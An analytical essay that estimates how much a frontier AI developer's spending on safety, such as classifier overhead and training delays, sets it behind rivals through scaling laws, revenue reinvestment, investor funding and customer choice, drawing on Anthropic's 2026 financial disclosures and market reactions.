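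These overheads apply to serving customers, which Tom's Hardware estimates took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. If the 23.7% overhead had come entirely out of the compute for training, research and internal use, it would have taken about 10% of it, a delay of 24 days at 5x growth or 14 days at 15x. The 50% design would have taken about a fifth, a delay of 51 or 30 days. These shares nearly match the 10% and 20% in the table above. The January 2026 system takes about 0.4%, a delay of less than a day, so engineers removed nearly all of the overhead in about a year.

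Anthropic measured a product that it sells, and outsiders have not checked the figures. The figures also cover only one safeguard against one group of dangers. Testing before release, security and alignment research take additional resources, and delaying a release sets a developer back by the full length of the delay, whatever the growth rate.

### When the gap does widen

The lag stays fixed only if the share of compute spent on safety does. If more capable models need proportionally more safety work, the share rises. Suppose the careful developer's training compute then grows 4.5-fold a year while its rival's grows fivefold. Under this growth penalty, the careful developer has 10% less compute than its rival after one year, 19% less after two and 41% less after five. Its lag grows by 24 days every year, reaching about 120 days after five. The classifiers' share of compute fell instead.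 The share will also fall for any test that needs a set amount of compute, since a test that takes 10% of this year's budget will take 2% of next year's if the budget grows fivefold.

Safety work can also slow research. Epoch AI points out that AI developers spend most of their compute on experiments, not on the final training runs. A careful developer that runs fewer experiments will find fewer ways to use its chips well, and it will still lack those discoveries the next year. If the rival's methods improve tenfold a year, the careful developer's improve only eightfold, and compute grows fivefold for both, the careful developer falls another 21 days behind each year, as if it gave up a further 20% of its compute annually.

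That calculation assumes that the firms keep their discoveries to themselves. Epoch AI argues that discoveries leak, as researchers change jobs, talk to one another or work out a competitor's methods from public hints. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. A discovery no longer affects the gap once both firms know it. If each discovery took six months to leak, the careful developer would lack only the rival's most recent ones, and its lag would stop growing at about ten days. The outcome therefore depends less on how much the safety work slows research than on how well the leader keeps its secrets. AI models that speed up their own developers' research could strengthen the effect.

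Some innovations give a larger benefit to developers with more compute. Epoch AI's essay describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that scale. Such an innovation makes quality rise faster with compute, so the same 10% shortfall in compute causes a larger loss of quality. But each month's growth in compute also adds more quality, so the lag in days stays roughly the same. The essay treats the evidence as tentative because the experiment used models far smaller than commercial ones.

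A small difference in error usually makes a small difference in results, even on long tasks where mistakes accumulate. A model that fails at each step with a probability of 1% completes a 100-step job 36.6% of the time. Raising that probability by 1.9%, to 1.019%, to match the gap in reducible error, lowers the completion rate to 35.9%. However, a customer may need a model that completes the job at least 36% of the time, and for that customer only the first model is usable. The careful developer still reaches this threshold only 24 days after its rival. The effect of that delay depends on whether customers who signed up with the rival stay there, which the scaling laws don't predict.

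Finally, compute may grow more slowly, and then the same safety share causes a longer delay. Epoch AI has found that frontier training runs lengthen by about 1.4 times a year and will reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Once runs stop lengthening, 5x annual compute growth becomes about 3.6x, and a 10% share delays a developer by 30 days instead of 24. Epoch AI also expects that once the leading developers hold a much larger part of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend more directly on total chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. At 2.5x, and without software progress, a 10% share causes a delay of 42 days and a 20% share 89. The ratio of the two firms' errors would not change, and the lag would settle at its new length. But a developer that planned for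 a three-week delay would be six weeks behind without using a larger share of its compute for safety.

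## How strongly does revenue feed back into compute and better models?

The scaling-law calculations took each year's compute as given, but in practice developers pay for much of it with money from customers. This creates the reinvestment loop, in which more compute makes a better model, a better model earns more revenue, and that revenue buys the next year's compute.

### The loop as a product of three elasticities

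An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. Each step of the loop has its own, and multiplying them gives the feedback strength:

*feedback strength = compute-to-quality × quality-to-revenue × revenue-to-compute*

All three compare the careful developer with its rival, so growth in the whole market does not affect them. One round of the loop here is a year.

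Suppose the careful developer trains with 10% less compute than its rival. If quality means the inverse of reducible error, the scaling laws give a compute-to-quality elasticity of 0.18, so the developer's model is 1.9% worse. With an assumed quality-to-revenue elasticity of 5, its revenue is 9% lower. With an assumed revenue-to-compute elasticity of 0.8, it starts the next year with 7.3% less compute, before it spends anything new on safety. The feedback strength is the product of the three elasticities, 0.18 × 5 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the developer gives up another 10% of its compute to safety every year, its lag settles at about 85 days instead of 24.

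The table varies the two assumed elasticities. It keeps compute-to-quality at 0.18 and lets compute grow fivefold a year.

| Quality-to-revenue | Revenue-to-compute | Feedback strength | Long-run lag from a 10% safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 34 days |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 29 days |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 85 days |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 240 days |
| 7 | 0.8 | 1.01 | no limit |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.15 | no limit |

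If 1% more revenue leads to 1% more compute, each round of reinvestment yields a larger gain than the last once a 1% better model raises revenue by more than 5.6%. That threshold rises to 6.9% if 1% more revenue leads to only 0.8% more compute, and to 11% if it leads to 0.5% more.

The unit of quality doesn't matter, because measuring it in benchmark points would raise one elasticity and lower the next by the same factor. Only their product affects the result. This product is the response of relative revenue to relative compute, which is 0.9 in the worked example.

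### Train once, serve many

The loss formula leaves out part of that response, because a developer also needs chips to answer its customers' requests. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns. Training a model may take tens of thousands of chips, but each running copy needs only a few dozen, and the developer can run as many copies as its chips allow.

The argument rests on two assumptions. For a given model, twice the serving compute produces twice the output. Developers can also trade training compute against serving compute while holding performance constant. They can, for instance, train a small model on a large one's answers, which costs more in training and less in use. If ten times the training compute cuts the serving compute needed for a task by a factor of 10^*c*, the two assumptions together imply

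*output = constant × serving compute × (training compute)^c*

Epoch AI estimates that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, a developer that doubles both its training and its serving compute gets four times the output, because it can run twice as many copies of its model and each copy is twice as efficient.

By the same formula, a developer with 10% less of both kinds of compute than its rival produces 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the rival's output. If both firms sell everything they can produce at the same price, the elasticity of relative revenue with respect to relative compute is about 2, well above the 0.5 threshold beyond which the feedback loop runs away.

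Anthropic's shortage of compute relative to demand gives some support to the idea that developers sell all they can produce. The other conditions have less support. Epoch AI does not account for the fall in prices that extra output would cause. The trade-off between training and serving holds over only a few orders of magnitude, and for any particular task, more training eventually brings no useful gain. Rivals can also copy methods that make serving cheaper, and competition then pushes developers to pass the savings on to customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, partly because its price is lower. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts together reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters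 by about $600 million.

Epoch AI also applies the formula to an imagined economy in which AI systems make the chips and reinvest all their output. Growth there keeps accelerating, because every doubling of the chip stock also doubles training compute and so speeds up the next doubling. Today's developers have to sell their output to get money for chips.

### What the accounts show

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 and its amendments of 2 and 10 November give the most detailed accounts of any frontier developer. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, revenue rose from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion and compute costs rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, so compute costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55%. The 2026 figures are unaudited.

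The quarterly figures are less smooth. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives compute as a percentage of revenue for three of the quarters below. The other two are calculated by subtraction from the half-year totals.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | 251% |
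| April–June 2025 | $0.8 billion | $1.4 billion | 176% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.5 billion | 48% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | 58% |

Press reports conflict on how Anthropic divides its compute between customers and research. For the first half of 2026, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put research computing alone at $9.7 billion, while Tom's Hardware estimated $5.9 billion. Kahn's figure exceeds the whole compute bill, so it is probably the entire research and development budget, including salaries. Total operating costs were about $17.0 billion. Subtracting Kahn's figure, $2.4 billion for serving customers and $3.2 billion for sales, marketing and partners leaves a plausible $1.7 billion for everything else.

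The Tom's Hardware split implies that Anthropic spent about 51 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving and research compute. A developer with the same research budget but half the sales would have spent 87 cents, because research compute doesn't shrink with the number of customers. Anthropic earned almost $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving, and after partner fees and marketing it kept 66% of its revenue, or $10.7 billion. If the $9.7 billion is the research and development budget, Anthropic spent 90% of what it kept on R&D. At this level of reinvestment, losing customers would eventually reduce research.

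OpenAI has not published accounts of this kind. The journalist Ed Zitron made its 2025 results public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It paid close to half of those costs, about $17 billion or 1.3 times revenue, to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute and an investor. The comparison with Anthropic is rough, since some of the money may have paid for things other than compute, and OpenAI also had other suppliers.

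OpenAI's 2025 revenue was almost three times Anthropic's $4.6 billion, but Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 exceeded OpenAI's for all of 2025. If the feedback strength were well above 1, OpenAI's lead should have widened. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates, partly from a survey, that Anthropic now receives 55% of what US companies spend on language models through direct software connections, and OpenAI 31%. Anthropic's gain came largely from one product, its programming tool Claude Code. Even so, a smaller developer with much less revenue to reinvest took the lead in an important part of the market within about a year.

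### Does revenue determine the next year's compute?

Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold while its compute spending rose 3.8-fold. If the extra compute had caused all the extra revenue, the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute would be 2.0, almost exactly what Epoch AI's formula predicts at a *c* of 1. The match is probably a coincidence, because revenue would have risen a good deal without extra chips. The market was growing, Claude Code was new, and better methods made each chip more productive. The same calculation for the second to third quarters of 2026 gives an elasticity of 0.67.

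The timing also makes it hard to conclude from the figures that revenue paid for the compute. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it would have ordered many of its chips for early 2026 between mid-2024 and mid-2025, when its revenue was less than $0.8 billion a quarter. That revenue could not have supported the orders, which Anthropic placed because it expected to grow and because investors backed it. Once the chips arrived, they let it serve customers it would otherwise have turned away, so part of the correlation runs from compute to revenue.

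Revenue has nevertheless covered most of the bills as they fell due. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion and still held $131 billion. It had therefore spent only about $10 billion of outside money, while customers had paid it $20.9 billion since the start of 2025.

The orders Anthropic has already placed will fix much of its future compute. Press totals for them range from $475 billion to $807 billion, mainly because the October filing left the total blank and reporters added up different sets of contracts:

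- Kahn's $475 billion covers cloud computing alone, and he put the total with leased chips at up to $750 billion.
- NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) also arrived at $750 billion, but by adding up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation to existing commitments of more than $600 billion.
- *The New York Times* counted up to $807 billion, as Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, report. The Tom's Hardware range of $782 billion to $807 billion includes $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips at an estimated price.

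Anthropic filled in the blank on 2 November with $895.4 billion, and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that this total leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion in arrangements without fixed amounts, which would bring the full figure to between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion. That is higher than the press tallies partly because Anthropic did not describe all of its contracts individually. About half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

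A bad year for Anthropic's models would hardly reduce its compute in 2027, because the company has already ordered it. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of compute orders due in the year to September 2027, and it will owe most of that whether or not its models sell. The orders are 1.8 times its compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, which came to $39 billion at an annual rate. Revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $68 billion a year, slightly less than the orders, but Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and then raised tens of billions more by selling shares. A bad year would reduce how much compute the company was willing to order for 2028 and after.

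Part of the compute budget responds quickly to revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill was for chips on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than chips on multi-year ones. That is about half of the quarter's compute. A developer can therefore add chips within months when sales are strong and let short contracts lapse when sales are weak. Because the extra chips cost more, a given rise in revenue buys proportionally less compute.

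The third quarter is also a small natural test of whether a weaker competitive position reduces a developer's compute right away. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's models went through a rough patch in practical quality relative to rivals', and that customers disliked several of its releases. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's competing programming tool, has risen tenfold since early August, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, yet its compute spending rose by 77%. A single quarter cannot show the effect a year or two later, and some observers blame the slowdown on the season.

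Fixed compute orders could make this feedback much stronger after a large revenue shortfall. Suppose a developer with no savings expects $100 billion of revenue and has committed $70 billion of it. If revenue comes in 10% lower, its uncommitted revenue falls by a third, from $30 billion to $20 billion. Customers have promised far less in return. Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June 2026. Hindustan Times reports that chief executive Dario Amodei has said the company would go bankrupt if it bought compute for tenfold annual growth and got fivefold. Anthropic's cash makes bankruptcy unlikely for the next year or two. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that the company will need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup what it has promised to spend.

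### Developers with other sources of money

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and can use it to pay for AI models, so a model's sales have much less effect on the next year's compute. If model revenue pays for a fifth of a company's compute, a 10% fall in that revenue cuts the compute budget by 2%, an elasticity of 0.2. Even with a quality-to-revenue elasticity of 8, the feedback strength would be only 0.29.

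A careful developer without another business doesn't get the same protection. Suppose 10% of its revenue moves to a rival of the same size. If both firms depend on model sales and have a revenue-to-compute elasticity of 0.8, the careful developer's compute falls by 8% and the rival's rises by 8%. If the rival is a company like Google, its compute rises by only 2%, so the gap opens by about 10% instead of 16%. The feedback from revenue to compute is weaker in that case, but the rival could have outspent the careful developer from the start. Anthropic warns investors that many competitors for compute have far greater financial resources, and that many own data centres or design their own chips, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

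Part of what a developer earns goes to its competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud services and keep a fee on each sale, and all three offer models that compete with Claude. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has also promised to pay about $121 billion to Google's cloud business alone. A company that supplies its rival's chips gains from the rival's success and can use the proceeds to keep competing. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft work similarly.

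Large technology companies can also keep using their own models when those models lose customers elsewhere. Meta and Microsoft became huge customers of Anthropic, but have recently been pushing their staff towards models developed in-house. Their engineers use those models steadily, regardless of the models' current ranking.

### An estimate of the feedback strength

For a developer that depends on its own customers, the elasticity of compute with respect to revenue is probably about 0.5 over one year. Orders already placed fix much of the next year's compute, but short-term contracts let perhaps half of it vary. Over several years the elasticity is probably nearer 0.8, because few standalone developers can keep buying chips that their sales don't justify.

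How much revenue rises with compute is less certain. Epoch AI's formula implies that 1% more compute brings 2% more revenue if developers sell everything they produce at stable prices. The scaling-law exponent implies 0.36% more revenue if a 1% better model earns only 2% more. A reasonable middle guess is about 1%, which means a developer with 10% fewer chips earns about 10% less.

Together these give a feedback strength of 0.5 to 0.8 for a standalone developer, and about 0.2 for one whose other businesses pay for four-fifths of its compute. At a strength of 0.6, a 10% safety share would produce a long-run lag of about 60 days, compared with 24 days from the scaling laws alone. At 0.8, the lag would be 120 days. With a safety share of 1%, closer to the share Anthropic's latest classifiers use, the lag would be less than two weeks at either strength.

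The loop is therefore strong enough to multiply a safety cost several times over, but probably too weak to make it grow without limit. That would require a feedback strength above 1, which the estimate is too uncertain to rule out. If revenue responded to compute with an elasticity of even 1.3, a standalone developer's feedback strength over several years would pass 1. That could happen if most customers insisted on the single best model, or if investors withdrew money from whichever developer fell behind.

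## Does investors' money follow the model rankings?

Investors pay whatever costs a developer's customers don't cover. *Anthropic's IPO* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, so outside money covered about 64% of its operating costs. If investors favour the developer whose models look best, a careful developer that falls in the rankings could lose funding as well as customers.

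### How a belief can pay for itself

In *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), the fund manager George Soros called this kind of feedback reflexivity. Investors' beliefs about a company change the company, and the changes then affect what investors believe. One of his examples was the boom around 1970 in American mortgage trusts, which were funds that lent money on property. Suppose a trust has a million shares with $10 of assets behind each. Investors expect it to grow, so they buy a million new shares at $20 each. The trust now has $30 million of assets and two million shares, or $15 behind each. Investors' expectation of growth has raised the assets behind each share, and this can continue until they stop paying more than the assets are worth.

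In AI, the loop starts when investors come to think a developer's models are the best, or soon will be. They value the developer more highly, so it raises more money for each share it sells. As in the reinvestment loop, the money then buys compute for a better model, which confirms the investors' opinion.

A safety cost can reduce a developer's funding by delaying a model's release or lowering its benchmark scores. If investors had valued Anthropic 10% lower in September 2025 because of a late model, the roughly 7% stake it sold for $13 billion would have brought in $1.3 billion less. If all of the company's outside funding had shrunk by a tenth, its total budget would have shrunk by 6.4%. A 6.4% cut in compute would delay the next model by about 15 days if compute grows fivefold a year.

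Anthropic could also have raised the full $13 billion by selling 7.9% of the company instead of 7.1%. Owners who expect the company to grow severalfold would probably accept that, so the 15 days are closer to an upper limit.

If a developer sells investors the same stake at a lower valuation, the fall in valuation that cuts its budget by 10% is 10% divided by the share of its costs that investors cover. In 2025 that fall was about 16% for Anthropic and almost the same for OpenAI, whose operating loss was 62% of its costs. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operating loss had shrunk to $0.69 billion, about 4% of its costs, so no fall in valuation could have cut its budget by 10%. These percentages are rough because operating losses include stock-based pay, which uses no cash. Anthropic has also since raised enough to cover more than three years of compute orders at the level due in the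 coming year, so a low share price would take a long time to affect its training budget.

### Did the best-funded developer stay ahead?

Anthropic's fundraising fits the middle of the loop well. The first three rows below use the company's announcements, and the May 2026 round comes from Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. For the listing, Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* gives the valuation and the $81.3 billion that the share sale first raised. The amount in the table also includes $26 billion that large technology companies invested privately alongside the sale. It excludes the underwriters' option on extra shares, which took the public offering to about $93.5 billion.

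| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Stake sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
| November 2026 (listing) | about $107 billion | about $1.5 trillion | about 7% |

Anthropic gave up a similar stake each time but raised about 31 times as much money in the last round as in the first. A high valuation makes compute cheaper to finance.

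Anthropic's sales explain the rise in its valuation better than investors' enthusiasm does. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that the company's run rate, its current revenue scaled up to a year, grew about 47-fold in the sixteen months to May 2026. The valuation grew about 16-fold over roughly the same period, so the multiple of run rate that investors paid fell from about 60 to 20.5. This is the reverse of Soros's booms, in which prices rise faster than the business grows, although investors normally pay a lower multiple for a larger company.

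OpenAI's history fits reflexivity less well. In March 2025 it was the better-funded developer, raising money at a valuation of $300 billion, almost five times Anthropic's. Its valuation reached $852 billion a year later, but Anthropic's passed it in May 2026. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that in October OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money and telling investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. A strong model does seem to attract money, but it can do so even for a developer that has just fallen behind.

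Some developers have raised large sums without leading. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised about $2 billion in April 2025 at a reported valuation of $32 billion. It had not released a product, so its investors were betting on Sutskever. The French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion, with the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML as lead investor. Mistral had to sell a 14.5% stake, while Anthropic raised more than six times as much that month by selling a stake half that size. Elon Musk's xAI announced a $20 billion round in January 2026 and then merged into his rocket company SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public that June. SpaceX's other businesses helped to attract that money, and even with it, xAI has not held a lasting lead.

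A follower can still get funded, but on worse terms. A developer ranked third or fourth may be able to keep up if its investors have other reasons to back it, such as wanting a European supplier.

### What share prices show

Share prices could show how much investors care about rank, but until 2026 the frontier developers were either private or parts of much larger companies. The evidence from Alphabet, Google's parent, is anecdotal. Its shares fell by almost 8% in a day in February 2023, after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reports that they rose 7.35% on 30 November 2026, after the investment bank Jefferies placed Google's Gemini Neon model in the top tier. Neither move had much effect on Google's compute, which advertising pays for.

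When Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, it became the first publicly traded frontier developer whose shares depend almost entirely on its models. Eleven days later, chief executive Dario Amodei said that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks for safety reasons, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares rose 15.9%, from $91.88 to $106.45, adding roughly $195 billion to the company's market value, whereas they should have fallen if investors punished developers for falling behind.

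Commentators disagreed about how the delay affected the share price. MarketBeat's automated news alert *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* listed it among the day's negative headlines. The Chinese finance portal CFi.CN, in *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), thought Amodei's safety plans had reassured some investors.

Both agreed on another cause. MSCI, a company whose share indexes many funds copy, was adding Anthropic to its global index after trading closed that day. Funds that copy the index have to hold the shares whatever they think of the company's models, and they usually buy near the close. The shares were up 8.2% at 10:50 a.m. in New York, according to ПРАЙМ's *Anthropic отложила обучение новой модели ИИ минимум на шесть недель* (2026), so almost half of the gain came later. That timing fits index buying but doesn't prove it.

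The rise had also begun before the announcement. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the shares gained about 11% on the previous trading day and another 3% before Monday's opening. They were recovering from a low of $73.85 on 25 November, and several brokers had just begun to recommend them.

Economists usually measure the effect of news on a share's price by subtracting the market's move and comparing the remainder with the share's ordinary daily swings. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% that day, which leaves about 14%. But Anthropic had traded for only six days before the announcement, and its price had moved by 10% or more on some of them. If swings of 10% are ordinary, a 3% loss caused by the delay would be undetectable, and even a 10% loss would be hard to separate from the effect of the index buying. Investors may also have already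 known part of the news, since the prospectus had disclosed a training delay of more than a month.

The day's trading makes it unlikely that investors thought six weeks would make Anthropic lose its place at the frontier. If they had, buying by index funds could hardly have hidden the fall in its share price. A share price can fall even when index funds have to buy. SpaceX's shares fell almost 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

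### When the loop runs backwards

Reflexivity speeds decline as well as growth, and a fall in valuation hurts fundraising more than an equal rise helps it. A developer that needs $50 billion must sell 5% of itself at a valuation of $1 trillion, 10% at $500 billion and half at $100 billion. The owners can tolerate the first halving, but after several, no reasonable sale raises the money and the developer has to cut compute. Staff who are paid partly in shares also have more reason to leave as the price falls.

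Estimates of Anthropic's value fell quickly in the weeks before its listing. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers in early October thought the company was worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered that to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and the figures under discussion fell to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 dropped 6.4% on 5 November. Prediction markets moved much less. Mowshowitz says they fell about 4% on the third-quarter revenue figure, and thinks traders already knew about the company's period of weaker model quality.

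The last step down did not reflect Anthropic's rank, since a general fall in AI shares affects rivals too. Similarly, *Anthropic* (2026), by the research firm PitchBook, argues that a poor disclosure in either Anthropic's or OpenAI's prospectus would immediately lower investors' view of the other company. A shock to both developers widens the gap between them only if one depends more on new money. In a slump, the developer that has already raised its cash is safer, even if its models are slightly worse. Analysts quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* argued that the first developer to list might use up investors' demand for such shares.

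Circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products, makes the signals harder to interpret. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer orders $10 billion of chips, the chip maker reports higher sales and the developer reports a successful funding round and a larger compute budget. Both companies look stronger, although no AI user has paid for anything.

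Anthropic's largest suppliers are also among its largest backers. Daily Sabah reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. The total of as much as $73 billion is about a third of the $224.5 billion that Anthropic had promised to spend with the two companies when it filed its prospectus in October. According to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), the companies that invested privately alongside the listing included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, all of which sell chips or computing capacity.

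Higher valuations also improve the backers' accounts. *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Amazon's filing for the second quarter of 2026, where Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion because of the prices in Anthropic's funding rounds. A lower price would reverse some of that gain and could make Amazon less willing to invest again.

Money from suppliers probably helps a developer stay funded if it slips slightly in the rankings. A chip maker wants to keep its customers, and Nvidia has invested in dozens of AI companies besides Anthropic. In a general loss of confidence, this money would disappear for all developers at about the same time.

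### How much do investors add to the feedback?

The reinvestment loop gave a feedback strength of 0.5 to 0.8 for a developer that depends on its own customers. Taking the middle of that range, 0.65, for the part of the budget that customers pay, a rough combined figure is

*feedback strength = (1 − w) × 0.65 + w × r*

where *w* is the share of the budget that investors pay and *r* is the percentage by which their money shrinks for each 1% that the developer trails in compute.

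| Share paid by investors (*w*) | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (Anthropic, first half of 2026) | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 62% (OpenAI, 2025) | 0.56 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| 100% (no revenue) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The evidence on *r* is thin. Anthropic's valuation rose about 0.7% for each 1% growth in its revenue. If revenue moves in line with compute, that suggests an *r* somewhat below 1. The October episode suggests that investors can react much more strongly to disappointment, at least for a few weeks. An *r* of 0.5 to 1 seems reasonable for an ordinary lag of weeks, and an *r* above 1 for a lag that makes investors doubt the developer will ever catch up.

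On those figures, investors add almost nothing to the feedback for a developer in Anthropic's position, because its customers cover nearly all of its costs. That could change if its compute bills outgrow its sales. For a developer that relies mainly on outside money, the feedback strength is probably between 0.55 and 0.9, and it would pass 1 if *r* rose above about 1.2. A small safety cost is unlikely to push it past 1 alone, but it could if it came on top of a failed model or a market slump, when a developer with little cash would have to raise money at a bad time.

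## Do customers concentrate on the single best model?

How much revenue a lagging developer loses depends on how customers choose between models. In the reinvestment loop, the gap grows without limit if a model that is 1% better earns more than about 5.6% extra revenue. That would require customers to move together to the best model, even when the runner-up is nearly as good.

### How a small lead in quality could win most of the sales

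*The Economics of Superstars* (Sherwin Rosen, 1981) explains why a few performers earn enormous sums while others who are almost as good earn little. Listeners don't accept several mediocre concerts in place of one excellent one, so they pay more for the better singer. Singing for a thousand listeners also takes about the same effort as singing for ten, so the best singer can serve much of the market. When both conditions hold, a small difference in talent leads to a large difference in income.

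A developer is like the singer because it trains a model once and sells copies to everyone, though each answer still uses chip time. Whether customers pay a premium for the better model depends on what a mistake costs them. Suppose the rival's model fails on 5% of jobs and the careful developer's on 6%, and a failed job costs $50 to fix. The careful developer's model then costs the customer an extra 50 cents per job on average. If a job uses $1 of the careful developer's tokens, the rival can charge up to $1.50, a 50% premium for one percentage point of reliability. At equal prices, every customer of this kind picks the rival. If a failed job costs only $1 to fix, the rival's model saves the customer an average of one cent per job.

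Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) is about work in which one error spoils the whole result. When a model does a long job of this kind, cutting its error rate by 1% raises the share of jobs it finishes by roughly *n*%, where *n* is the expected number of errors per job. The 100-step job from the scaling-law calculations has one expected error, so a model with a 1% lower error rate finishes about 1% more jobs. A response of 5.6% would require 5.6 expected errors per job, but the model would then finish only about one attempt in 270, and few customers would pay for that. Long jobs alone therefore don't make revenue respond strongly enough for a runaway gap, unless customers also leave the weaker model for the better one.

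Long unsupervised jobs also seem to be a minority of what companies buy. Economists at Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, reasoned that companies would also use AI agents at weekends if the agents worked without supervision. But Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). An employee who checks the output can ask again after a mistake, losing minutes instead of the whole job. The test would miss agents that work only during business hours, such as those that answer customers.

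### Limits on the best model's share

Rosen's model allows for crowding, which makes a seller's service worse as the audience grows. In AI, crowding happens when a developer runs short of chips. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model because it could not serve everyone who wanted it. The customers it turned away had to use something else, so such a shortage protects a careful developer that is slightly behind, provided it has chips to spare.

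Customers may also stop paying for quality they don't need. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) proposes a simple formula for the price at which a developer can sell a given number of tokens:

*price = ω × f(quality) − δ × tokens sold*

The function *f* converts quality into what customers will pay, and *ω* and *δ* are constants. If *f* rises in proportion to quality and running costs are small, the highest revenue the developer can earn rises with the square of quality, so a 1% better model earns about 2% more. If each improvement is worth less to customers than the one before, the gain is less than 2%. The formula has no term for a rival's quality, so it covers customers who use more AI as it improves but not those who switch developers.

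### What happens when a new model arrives

OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives app developers access to hundreds of models through one connection, publishes each model's daily use. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected these figures for 249 models between 11 January and 11 April 2025. He then compared the use of competing models before and after the releases of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

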